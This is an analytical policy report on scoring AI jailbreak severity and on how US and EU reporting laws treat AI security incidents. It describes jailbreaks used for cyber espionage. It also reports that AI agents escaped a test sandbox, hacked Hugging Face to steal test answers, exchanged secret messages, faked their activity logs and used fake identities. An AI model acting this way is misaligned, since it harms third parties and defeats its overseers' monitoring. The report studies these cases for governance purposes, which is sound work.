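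| Low-risk dual use | Finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests but block a large fraction as part of the safety margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analysing logs, installing patches | Allow; any blocks are probably false positives |

Most of what the Amazon researchers obtained fits the low-risk row. The code that demonstrated an exploit is harder to place. Writing it resembles exploit development, which is in the high-risk row, and Anthropic says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. But even Claude Haiku 4.5 could write this one, so it added almost nothing to what an attacker could already do. Anthropic relied on this point when it called the whole finding routine defensive work, though someone who applied the list literally could reasonably disagree.

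### What the repair cost

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique described in the Amazon report in over 99 per cent of cases. The company says the model may still give information in a very small fraction of cases, but without enough detail to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user receives a notice and Opus 4.8 answers instead. Researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong.

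The new classifier also flags more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic acknowledges this but has not said how many more. Outsiders therefore know how well the repair works against one technique but can't judge whether that justifies the extra false alarms. Even a small increase could affect many people. If users sent ten million harmless coding requests a day, wrongly flagging an extra 0.5 per cent would interrupt 50,000 of them.

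Moussouris had warned that the behaviour could not "meaningfully be fixed" and that any attempt would weaken the model for defenders. Anthropic blocked the technique, so the first part of her warning was too strong unless "meaningfully" meant without hurting defenders. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she says the second part came true and points out that most organisations will never qualify for Mythos 5. These include organisations like the hospital in the STPA-Sec example, where the classifier flagged an engineer's request for help during an intrusion as dangerous.

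The switch to Opus 4.8 limits the damage. Opus 4.8 could find every flaw described in the Amazon report, so a defender with a simple problem may lose little. A defender looking for a subtle flaw loses more, because Fable 5 should be better at finding those.

Independent tests give an idea of how much a wide margin can reduce a model's usefulness, although they measured the safeguards that Fable 5 had at launch. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 answered 93 per cent of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond correctly. When the testers counted refusals as failures, its score fell to 56 per cent, and it dropped from second place to 94th. The effect was much smaller on Agents' Last Exam, a test for AI agents. Fable 5 passed 22.8 per cent of the tasks it handled itself, and the combined pass rate was 22.0 per cent with the tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 included. A wide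 margin therefore mainly affects people who work in the subjects that the classifiers cover.

After launch, developers can again change what counts as a jailbreak. Anthropic has since adjusted Fable 5's biology classifiers to block many fewer harmless requests. Some prompts that would have counted as minor biology jailbreaks in June are presumably permitted now.

### How the CJS scale works

Anthropic drafted the CJS scale with its Glasswing partners and had named Amazon, Microsoft and Google among its collaborators on the project. Amazon's researchers had also written the report that led to the suspension. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes the scale as a way to help companies and governments discuss the risks when users bypass a model's restrictions.

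An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Widely available tools can do the same | The model produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth | How many targets, tasks or types of attack it works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many different targets or attacks |
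| Ease of weaponization | How much effort it takes to turn a known jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker could obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

Capability gain depends on how much the answer adds to an attacker's knowledge of hacking, while ease of weaponization depends on how good the attacker has to be at prompting language models. A jailbreak that took an expert prompter a week to get working could still help a professional hacker greatly. Unreliable answers lower the capability gain. If the model gives 20 possible attacks and only one works, the attacker still needs the expertise to recognise it.

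The assessor starts with capability gain. If it is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise the assessor scores the other three axes, and the sum of all four scores determines a provisional level from 0 to 4. Levels 1 to 4 are low, medium, high and critical. Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below.

The assessor can then raise the level but not lower it. Anthropic suggests three possible reasons for raising it. The model may have produced something alarming in itself, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique is narrow or unreliable. The developer may have no fix available soon, or the jailbreak may become much worse when combined with others. For the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that attackers are using to devastate a power grid, Anthropic says it will begin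 deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor its main reporting channels, including the one for cyber jailbreaks, around the clock.

Anthropic illustrates the first axis, capability gain, with Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, which many programs use to record their activity. Anthropic imagines that someone jailbreaks an AI model in December 2021, when the flaw became public, and gets it to find the flaw. It assumes that no other tool or model could have done so. The capability gain is then above zero, so the other three axes count, and the jailbreak is fairly severe. If someone jailbreaks a present-day model to do the same thing, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every vulnerability scanner can already detect Log4Shell.

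The same reasoning applies to the Amazon report. Asking a model to fix code takes very little skill, and anyone could read about the technique after Moussouris described it, so the scores for ease and discoverability would have been high. But if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, the capability gain was zero and those scores would not have counted.

Someone who suspected that the technique could unlock more of Fable 5's abilities would dispute that zero. They could test this by giving Fable 5 and weaker models the same request about unfamiliar code and comparing the flaws each found. Using the scale in June would have led both sides to this experiment, which could have settled their argument even though the scale itself would not have.

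### Adding safety scores to security scores

Capability gain is a safety measure because it concerns the harm the model could add to the world. Ease and discoverability are closer to security measures because they describe how hard it is for an adversary to get past the safeguards. Breadth is partly both, since a broad jailbreak can do more harm and also shows that the safeguards share a weakness.

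EchoLeak's 7.5 came from CVSS, a scoring system for software flaws. Like the CJS scale, CVSS combines damage with ease of attack, but a scorer could use it to give the same 7.5 to a prompt that only made a chatbot swear. That prompt would score zero on the CJS scale because it wouldn't help a hacker. Intigriti, a bug bounty company, argues that CVSS is still the right tool for many AI security findings but fits AI safety less well.

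An older scale for jailbreaks leaves out added harm altogether. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* gives a score from 0 to 10:

Score = 10 × (0.25 × *V* + 0.15 × *M* + 0.30 × *R* + 0.30 × *F*)

*V* and *M* are the shares of AI companies and of models that the technique works on, *R* is the share of test subjects someone can adapt it to, and *F* is the average quality of the answers. In 0DIN's example, a technique works on three of five companies' products and seven of ten models, can be adapted to two of three subjects, and produces answers of 80 per cent quality. It scores 6.95. The score usefully measures how well a technique defeats protections in general, but not whether the answers help anyone do something they could not do before.

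The two scales can even move in opposite directions. When a technique works on more companies' models, its 0DIN score rises, but its CJS capability gain may fall because an attacker who can get the same help from several models gains less from any one of them. 0DIN's scale is closer to the property test, whereas CJS prioritizes harm.

CJS adds its scores, although expected harm is normally a product, such as the damage from an attack multiplied by the number of attacks. Adding can be reasonable if every point multiplies the danger by the same factor. For example, if each point triples the danger, a jailbreak that scores *a* and *b* on two axes is 3^*a* × 3^*b* = 3^(*a*+*b*) times as dangerous as one that scores zero on both. This fits Anthropic's intention for the levels to rise exponentially.

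But a zero on such a scale would multiply the danger by 3^0 = 1 instead of reducing it to nothing. A jailbreak that produced useless answers could therefore still get a high total if it was broad, easy and famous. The rule that zero capability gain ends the scoring prevents this, but it does not help when a jailbreak is slightly useful. Suppose, as a simplification, that every axis runs from 0 to 4. A famous one-line prompt that gives beginners a little help on many tasks might score 1 + 4 + 4 + 4 = 13. A secret technique that helps experts attack power grids might score 4 + 2 + 2 + 0 = 8. An assessor could raise the second to critical but could not lower the first, so engineers might still spend their time on the less dangerous one.

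The discoverability score also depends on whether the person who found the jailbreak publishes it. The score can be zero if they keep it confidential, and it rises to the maximum if they publish. This accurately reflects the immediate danger, but it also means that a developer can give a confidential report low priority partly because the researcher behaved responsibly. A researcher whose report has stalled could then raise its severity by publishing, which coordinated disclosure should prevent. The scale would work better if developers also calculated the severity level for the day the technique became public, and used that level to decide how quickly to fix it.

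### Developers as their own examiners

The security newsletter Resilient Cyber considers the four axes a solid foundation but objects to leaving control of the scale to the companies whose models it grades. A non-profit, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, owns CVSS, although software companies often use it to score their own flaws. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have already described developers disputing the severity of jailbreaks that outsiders reported.

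The rule against lowering a level gives some protection against self-interested scoring, but only after the first scores are in. A developer who wants a low rating can judge the capability gain to be zero, which ends the scoring. This judgement needs the most outside scrutiny. For an important finding, a body such as CAISI could run the comparison with other models itself and publish the result without the dangerous details.

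Resilient Cyber would prefer the scale to merge with an independent organisation's work, preferably the AI Vulnerability Scoring System from OWASP, a non-profit known for its lists of common software weaknesses. The author discloses being a founding member of that project. The other founding members include people from Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, so moving the scale there would reduce the developers' influence but not remove it.

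The newsletter's second criticism is that the draft pays too little attention to where a company uses the model. The same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. CVSS had a similar problem because many organisations decided what to repair first using only its basic score, which measures how severe a flaw could be in theory. The US cybersecurity agency CISA has since replaced its CVSS-based repair rules for federal agencies with a method that considers, among other things, whether attackers are using a flaw. A CJS level could mislead officials in the same way if they treated it as an instruction rather than as one piece of evidence.

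In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, proposed its own rating system in the style of CVSS. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* that it grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment, which closely resemble three of Anthropic's four axes. The clearest change is that an industry body now backs such a system, which reduces the risk that every company will use a different scale. However, the forum's members are developers, so the industry would still be grading itself.

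A shared severity scale would fill a gap in the safety policies of the Frontier Model Forum's members. The Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says that every member has published a policy treating advanced cyber threats as a key risk. These policies generally set capability thresholds at which a model needs stronger safeguards. A shared scale could help members decide what to do when someone gets past those safeguards.

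### A baseline that moves

The Log4Shell example depends on knowing what attackers can already do, which changes whenever somebody releases a new model. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) used the term "baselining challenge" for the problem of choosing what to compare a model with, and called it an open question.

By September 2026, Fasano and colleagues had tested GLM-5.3, a model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI that anyone can download. It could build complete software exploits by itself, as Mythos Preview had done in the spring, and simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards in place. Anthropic competes with Zhipu and benefits from the comparison, but CAISI also published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities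 in September.

Suppose a researcher had found a jailbreak in June that made Fable 5 build complete exploits. No widely available model was as good at this then, so the capability gain would have been high. After GLM-5.3 appeared, an assessor could score the same jailbreak much lower, perhaps at zero if the two models were equally good. The rule against lowering a level wouldn't prevent this, because the assessor would be calculating afresh against a new baseline, as in the Log4Shell example. The score would fall because another company had released a model with weak safeguards, even though the public would be in more danger than before.

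The lower score is defensible as a way to judge how much Anthropic can achieve by fixing the jailbreak. An attacker who already has GLM-5.3 gains little from Fable 5, and a stricter classifier would inconvenience defenders for little benefit. But the score would be a poor guide for a government that wants to know how dangerous AI systems are as a whole.

It could also excuse every developer at once. If two developers have equally capable models with equally weak safeguards, each could claim that a jailbreak of its model adds nothing because attackers could use the other model. Both jailbreaks would then score zero, even though attackers would be worse off if both developers repaired them. Anthropic's draft compares a jailbreak with "comparable publicly deployed resources", but it is unclear whether these include models that an attacker would first have to jailbreak. Leaving those models out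 of the baseline would prevent this circular reasoning. It would not help with GLM-5.3 in practice, since nobody can withdraw the copies that people have already downloaded.

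## Three incidents under the reporting laws of California, New York and the EU

A severity scale can help a developer decide how quickly to repair a jailbreak, and reporting laws may require the developer to tell a government about it. California's law has applied since January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. The European Union has one law for AI and another for digital products in general. These laws differ in what a company must report, so the same event can require an urgent report under one and none under another.

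### A jailbreak, a spying campaign and a series of tests

The unused jailbreak is a hypothetical event involving the invented researcher from the discussion of bug bounties, who had found a jailbreak for chemical weapons. Here the jailbreak is universal, the researcher reports it privately to a developer, nobody else learns of it, and nobody comes to harm.

The espionage campaign was a real incident that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. Anthropic said that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. The group got into a small number of them. The attackers deceived Claude about who they were and what the work was for. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work, while people made a few important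 decisions in each intrusion. This was a jailbreak rather than a prompt injection because the attackers were Claude's own users.

The test intrusions happened in 2026 without an attacker. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) reports that the company had turned off the classifiers that normally block such work and confined the models to a sandbox, an isolated environment without internet access. In July the models got out and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, to find the answers to the test. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents, according to Silicon Canals, and Meta disclosed one too. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that in 10 of 122 runs at the UK's AI Security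 Institute, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Nobody had told the models to attack these targets, and OpenAI's models had not needed a jailbreak because the company had relaxed their safeguards itself.

### "Critical safety incidents" in California and New York

California's law, usually called SB 53, applies to companies that train the largest models. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, lists four kinds of "critical safety incident":

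- Someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), changes them or steals them, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and a person dies or is injured.
- A model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring", outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

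A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", or evade the control of its developer or user.

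The developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) has almost the same definition, but the deadline is 72 hours. Under the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026), the 72 hours can start before the developer is certain that an incident has occurred, once it knows enough for "a reasonable belief" that one has. Reports go to an office in the Department of Financial Services. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

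The unused jailbreak requires no report in either state. It creates a risk of catastrophe, but that risk has not materialized. The model also did not deceive its developer, since the researcher was the one trying to get around the safeguards. However, the laws forbid developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that knew of the jailbreak and kept assuring the public that its model could not help with chemical weapons might break the law. Somebody outside the company would have to learn of the jailbreak before anyone could enforce that rule.

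Both laws also rule out the circular reasoning that Anthropic's draft severity scale may permit. They exclude dangerous information from catastrophic risk only if it is publicly accessible "from a source other than a foundation model". A developer can therefore claim the exclusion if the information is in a public textbook, but not if the only other source is a competitor's chatbot.

SB 53 was not yet in force during the espionage campaign, but a repeat today would probably not require a report either, because the known damage was far below the thresholds. Even a much more destructive campaign might not count. The laws cover expert-level help only with weapons of mass destruction, and cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. The attackers made some of the decisions themselves, though one could argue that a few approvals are not meaningful oversight when the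 model does most of the work. If those approvals do count as meaningful oversight, the duty to report becomes weaker the more closely criminals supervise the model, which is hard to justify from the victims' point of view.

The test intrusions are the closest case. Arnold and Llerena concluded in July that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in. Three of the four categories require actual harm on a scale that did not occur, so only the category about deception could apply. They thought the models might have used deceptive techniques, but the public did not yet know whether the models had tried to hide anything. They also thought the test exception arguably did not apply, because OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking in a sandbox, not an attack on a real company. The hardest condition to meet was a materially higher catastrophic risk.

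California took a similar view. Mission Local reports that Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told lawmakers on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold".

Evidence published later that month makes the deception condition easier to meet. According to Mission Local, an independent report by the research organisations METR and Redwood Research found that agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI found that agents had begun leaving messages in May, during ordinary training runs, where an exception for tests is harder to invoke. It is still unclear whether the incident meets the condition of catastrophic risk. A prosecutor could quote OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which calls the incident a "warning shot" and accepts that agents can now take dangerous actions that no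 human directed, but stealing the answers to a test is far less serious than killing 50 people.

The other test intrusions fit the definition less well, because the state laws count deception only when the model directs it at its developer. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, found no attempt at concealment in the four cases the company had disclosed by then. One agent in the British tests used fake identities, but it did so to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to approve malicious code.

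OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events that reveal dangerous abilities or failures of safety and security, even before anyone is hurt. This is a better principle, because a government would almost certainly learn of an accident that killed 50 people even without a special law. But the requirement would need a severity threshold, because a state office could not usefully investigate every universal jailbreak.

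### "Serious incidents" under the EU AI Act

The AI Act has two reporting duties. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025) distinguishes Article 73, which covers high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, from Article 55, which covers general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. Article 55 applies to the models behind Claude and ChatGPT, so their developers must report serious incidents to the AI Office, which is part of the Commission.

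The Act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A single death is enough, so the threshold is much lower than in California or New York.

The Act requires developers to report "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. A voluntary Code of Practice, which Anthropic and OpenAI have signed, adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity. It also requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident (Future of Life Institute, 2025). According to the law firm BCLP, the deadline is two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five for a serious cybersecurity breach. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis*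 (2025) notes that a developer may have to report an incident if it reasonably suspects, but is not certain, that its model was responsible.

The Code's five-day category matters because the Act's list of harms does not include cybersecurity breaches. A company that had signed the Code could still argue that a break-in without serious harm was not a serious incident. That would be a narrow reading of a deadline written for breaches, but only the Act is binding.

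The unused jailbreak is not a serious incident, because it has harmed nobody. However, signatories to the Code give the AI Office a report on each model's risks before release, and they must update it if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for accepting those risks no longer holds. A universal jailbreak for chemical weapons could well provide such grounds, though the company makes that judgment itself. This is the closest any of these laws comes to requiring a company to tell an authority about a jailbreak that nobody has misused.

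The espionage campaign is a much stronger case for an incident report. Attackers used Claude to break into real organisations, which is a cybersecurity breach on any ordinary reading, and theft of personal data could also infringe fundamental rights. If the breaches were serious, Anthropic would have had five days to report them after learning of Claude's involvement. It published its account about two months after detecting the campaign. The duty may not have applied yet, depending on which version of Claude the attackers used. The rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to bring models released before that date into compliance.

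Companies may hesitate to report because they fear admitting fault. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* says the Commission does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, but the law firm doubts whether this will hold in practice.

### Does the exemption for research cover the tests?

It is unclear whether the AI Act applies to the test intrusions. By mid-October 2026 the Commission had reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contain and test their models. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, possibly that month. But some lawyers argue that a research exemption excludes such tests from the Act, according to an October article in The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*.

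The exemption covers "research, testing or development activity" before a developer places a model on the market or puts it into service. OpenAI can argue that its test fits this description exactly. The model that did most of the hacking was an internal prototype, and OpenAI (2026) says it never intended to release it.

The argument is weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which was also involved. FAR.AI, an outside organization, was testing that model in the same week Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. If GPT-5.6 Sol was already on the European market, its developer's activity was no longer pre-release research. The same would be true of Anthropic's tests if they used a released Claude model.

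The Commission could also point to Article 55 of the Act, which requires developers to assess and reduce systemic risks that may come from "the development" of a model, as well as from its sale and use. The word "development" would mean little if everything before release were exempt. Another provision denies the exemption to "testing in real world conditions", but this probably helps the Commission less than it seems to, because the Act uses the phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory and OpenAI meant to keep its models inside one.

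Lawmakers can exempt laboratory work because it normally affects nobody outside the laboratory. That reason no longer applies once a model has broken into another company, though a court might still follow the literal words of the exemption. Even if the Commission wins this argument, it may have trouble punishing a late report about Hugging Face. *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of the Commission's enforcement powers, which was about two weeks after the break-in became public.

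### Exploited vulnerabilities under the Cyber Resilience Act

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act is a security law for products with digital elements, from routers to phone apps. Its reporting duty has applied since 11 September 2026, according to NCSC Ireland's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026). The law firm Jones Day (2026) notes that the duty covers products already on sale and that most of the Act's other rules apply only from December 2027. None of the events described here was reportable under the Act when it happened, but similar events might be now.

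A manufacturer must report an "actively exploited" vulnerability in its product to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, and to a national response team. According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, the manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours, a full notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available.

The Act doesn't name chat models, so whether it covers a model on its developer's servers depends on its general definitions. A product includes any remote data processing that the manufacturer is responsible for and that the product needs to perform one of its functions. A chatbot that people use only through a web browser is probably a service, not a product. But ChatGPT's phone app and Claude Code are programs that people install, and neither works without its model. The model is therefore arguably part of a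 product, even though the same model might fall outside the Act when someone uses it in a browser.

It is also unclear whether a jailbreak counts as a vulnerability. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines cyber threats broadly enough to include harm to people who do not use the system, so the definition could cover a jailbreak. Developers usually define vulnerabilities more narrowly. OpenAI's policy for assigning CVE numbers covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems and data, and explicitly excludes jailbreaks. A company that applied the same exclusion when reporting under the Act would not report jailbreaks.

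The duty to report also depends on intent. ScanDog's *What Changes in 2026 and 2027 under the Cyber Resilience Act?* explains that a vulnerability is actively exploited when there is reliable evidence that "a malicious actor" has used it without the system owner's permission. The developer need not report the unused jailbreak, because the researcher who found it is not malicious. The spies were plainly malicious, so a similar campaign through Claude Code could require a warning within 24 hours if the authorities accepted that a jailbreak is a vulnerability.

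In the test intrusions, the agents exploited flaws in other companies' software, so any duty to report would fall on the makers of that software, not on OpenAI. The makers may not have to decide whether an AI agent that is trying to pass a test is a malicious actor, because the Act also requires them to report severe incidents that affect a product's security, regardless of malice.

### What each law requires

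The table shows how the laws would treat similar events in January 2027, when all of them will be in force.

| Event | SB 53 and RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Cyber Resilience Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unused universal jailbreak | No report | No incident report, but perhaps an update to the model's risk report | No report |
| Espionage campaign | Probably no report | To the AI Office within 5 days, if the breach is serious | Arguably to ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours |
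| Intrusions during tests | Doubtful; if required, to California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours | Disputed; to the AI Office within 5 days if the research exemption does not apply | Probably no report from the AI developer; perhaps one within 24 hours from the maker of the exploited software |

The state laws and the AI Act are safety laws, and they sort events mainly by harm. Under the Cyber Resilience Act, the first test is whether a protection was breached, and the second, for vulnerabilities, is whether an attacker acted with bad intent. The unused jailbreak fits neither approach because it breaches a protection without harm or malice. Yet it may be the event that a government could do most about, since there is still time to act. The test intrusions also fit neither approach. They breached protections and did some harm, but the harm was too small for the state laws, and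 nobody intended the intrusions.

Voluntary disclosure has filled part of this gap. OpenAI connected its models to the Hugging Face break-in on 20 July and said so publicly the next day. If every reporting period had started on 20 July, reports would have been due on 23 July in New York, 25 July under the Code and 4 August in California. But staff had noticed some of the agents' misbehaviour in May and June. Under New York's "reasonable belief" rule, a regulator might ask whether the period should have started when the first employee saw the misbehaviour or when a manager understood what it meant.

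### An intrusion for the victim, a misaligned model for the developer

When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it did not know that OpenAI's models were responsible. KQED quotes its statement that the event matched the "agentic attacker" scenario the industry had been forecasting. The company later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). For Hugging Face, this was a security failure, because its engineers had to remove the intruder, close the flaws and replace stolen passwords, as they would have if the intruder had been a human spy.

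OpenAI also first described its case as a security incident, in a July announcement under the heading "Security". By late August it was also calling the models' behaviour misaligned, meaning that they had pursued goals their developer did not intend. According to CyberScoop's summary, OpenAI's technical report found a failure of alignment as much as of security. Anthropic likewise judged its models' behaviour misaligned. It had told them that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they pursued their tasks recklessly despite evidence that the targets were real.

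The tests from the start of this reference divide the event in the same way. Under the intent test, it was a safety failure because it was an accident. Under the direction test, it was a security failure for Hugging Face, whose system was harmed from outside, and a safety failure for OpenAI, whose system caused the harm. Under the property test, it was a security failure even without a human adversary, because the sandbox failed to keep the models in.

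Both labels were useful because they led to different fixes. On the security side, OpenAI strengthened its sandboxes and restricted internet access. But these measures could not explain why the models tried to get out. The company found that cheating and unauthorised messages between agents had become more common during training, and that agents rarely gave up on tasks they could not solve. So it also tightened its alignment requirements and put more computing power into monitoring the models' reasoning. It brought in the security company CrowdStrike to help check what had happened on the networks, while METR and Redwood Research studied the models' behaviour.

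Treating an incident as only a security failure had already caused trouble at OpenAI. In early July the agents' activity brought down an internal OpenAI service. The security team found signs of a break-in, rebuilt the service and revoked the agents' credentials. Another team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet in late May, but the people leading the July response did not understand what the messages meant. Tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet by 8 July. At Petro Rabigh, engineers had mistaken an attack for a mechanical fault and restarted the plant. OpenAI's responders made nearly the opposite mistake by repairing a security hole without recognising the fault in the models using it.

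### The clearinghouse in the US executive order

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. However, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an order President Trump signed on 2 June, gave the Treasury 30 days to work with the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and others to form a clearinghouse for sharing AI cybersecurity findings. AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure can take part voluntarily.

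The clearinghouse is meant to coordinate the search for "software vulnerabilities", confirm them, decide which to fix first and help distribute patches. This is useful because AI models can now find flaws faster than people can repair them, and several companies may unknowingly be scanning the same program.

The order does not mention jailbreaks. Although a model is software, a jailbreak is a poor example of a software vulnerability, because nobody scans a chat model for jailbreaks in order to send its users a patch. The clearinghouse could more easily handle a jailbreak's results than the jailbreak itself. If someone tricked a model into finding an unknown flaw in a hospital's software, the clearinghouse would cover the flaw but probably not the trick. It could also handle the software flaws that OpenAI's agents discovered during their escape, but it has no stated role in examining why the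 agents looked for them.

The order also invites developers to let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get access. It says that this part creates no mandatory licence for releasing a model. Ten days later, the government used export controls to force Fable 5 offline over a jailbreak. The order had provided no procedure for that kind of finding.

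## The UK AI Security Institute and the labs: who owns the problem

A government needs people who can test jailbreaks in order to judge them, and Britain founded the AI Safety Institute (AISI) for this kind of work in November 2023. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025.

### What the new name changed in Britain

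The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* listed the risks the institute would study, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office. The institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but Kyle said its work "won't change".

Ten days later Kyle (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, told Parliament that the staff had always had these priorities and that other programmes in the department dealt with bias. This is hard to reconcile with the institute's original purpose. According to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*, Rishi Sunak, who founded it as prime minister, wanted it to study everything from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme risks.

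Kyle kept one risk that involves no attacker. In a letter to the chair of the Commons science committee, Kyle (2025) warned that harm might come from AI models themselves as well as from people misusing them. Under the intent test, harm from the models themselves would be a safety risk, but the government counted it as a security risk, apparently because it could be so severe. "Security" in the institute's name is therefore closer to national security than to any of the three tests.

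The institute's work on jailbreaks changed little after the renaming. AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, published ten days before it, recommends five steps. A developer states what its safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must withstand, lists the safeguards, gathers evidence that they work, plans regular retests, and then decides whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient. The paper excludes measures against theft of the model, which it calls security safeguards. By September 2025, in *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security*, the institute was using "security" for its tests of safeguards against misuse.

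AISI also continued research with a weaker connection to security. Its May 2025 *Our Research Agenda* covers autonomous systems, AI's influence on people and the effects of AI's wide use in society. For autonomous systems, the institute uses STPA, the method that STPA-Sec extends. It has since published work on flattery by chatbots and on whether chatbots misinform voters. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, read MPs a letter in which the institute warned that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Byrne (2026) provides the transcript in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the institute also found "significant limitations" in current safety methods.

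Critics of the renaming disagreed about what was wrong with it. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, feared that the government would leave a range of harms unaddressed. AI Now, another research institute, saw a turn towards military uses of AI. Bhatti's complaint in *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions* was nearly the opposite, that the AI Security Institute was still preoccupied with narrow risks when it could have helped people put AI to use.

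Among the defenders, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group ARI, thought the work mattered more than the name because "security and safety are issues that go hand in hand" (quoted in MacKenzie, *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*).

Birtwistle was right about bias, which does not appear in any later title on the institute's blog. His wider fear looks exaggerated, since work on persuasion, misinformation and loss of control has continued. But titles do not show how many people work on each subject.

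### A larger change in the United States

On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which removed "safety" from the name without adding "security". In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI would test models for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons" and look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign models. It would also assess international competition in AI and oppose burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. Kyle did not give the British institute these last two tasks.

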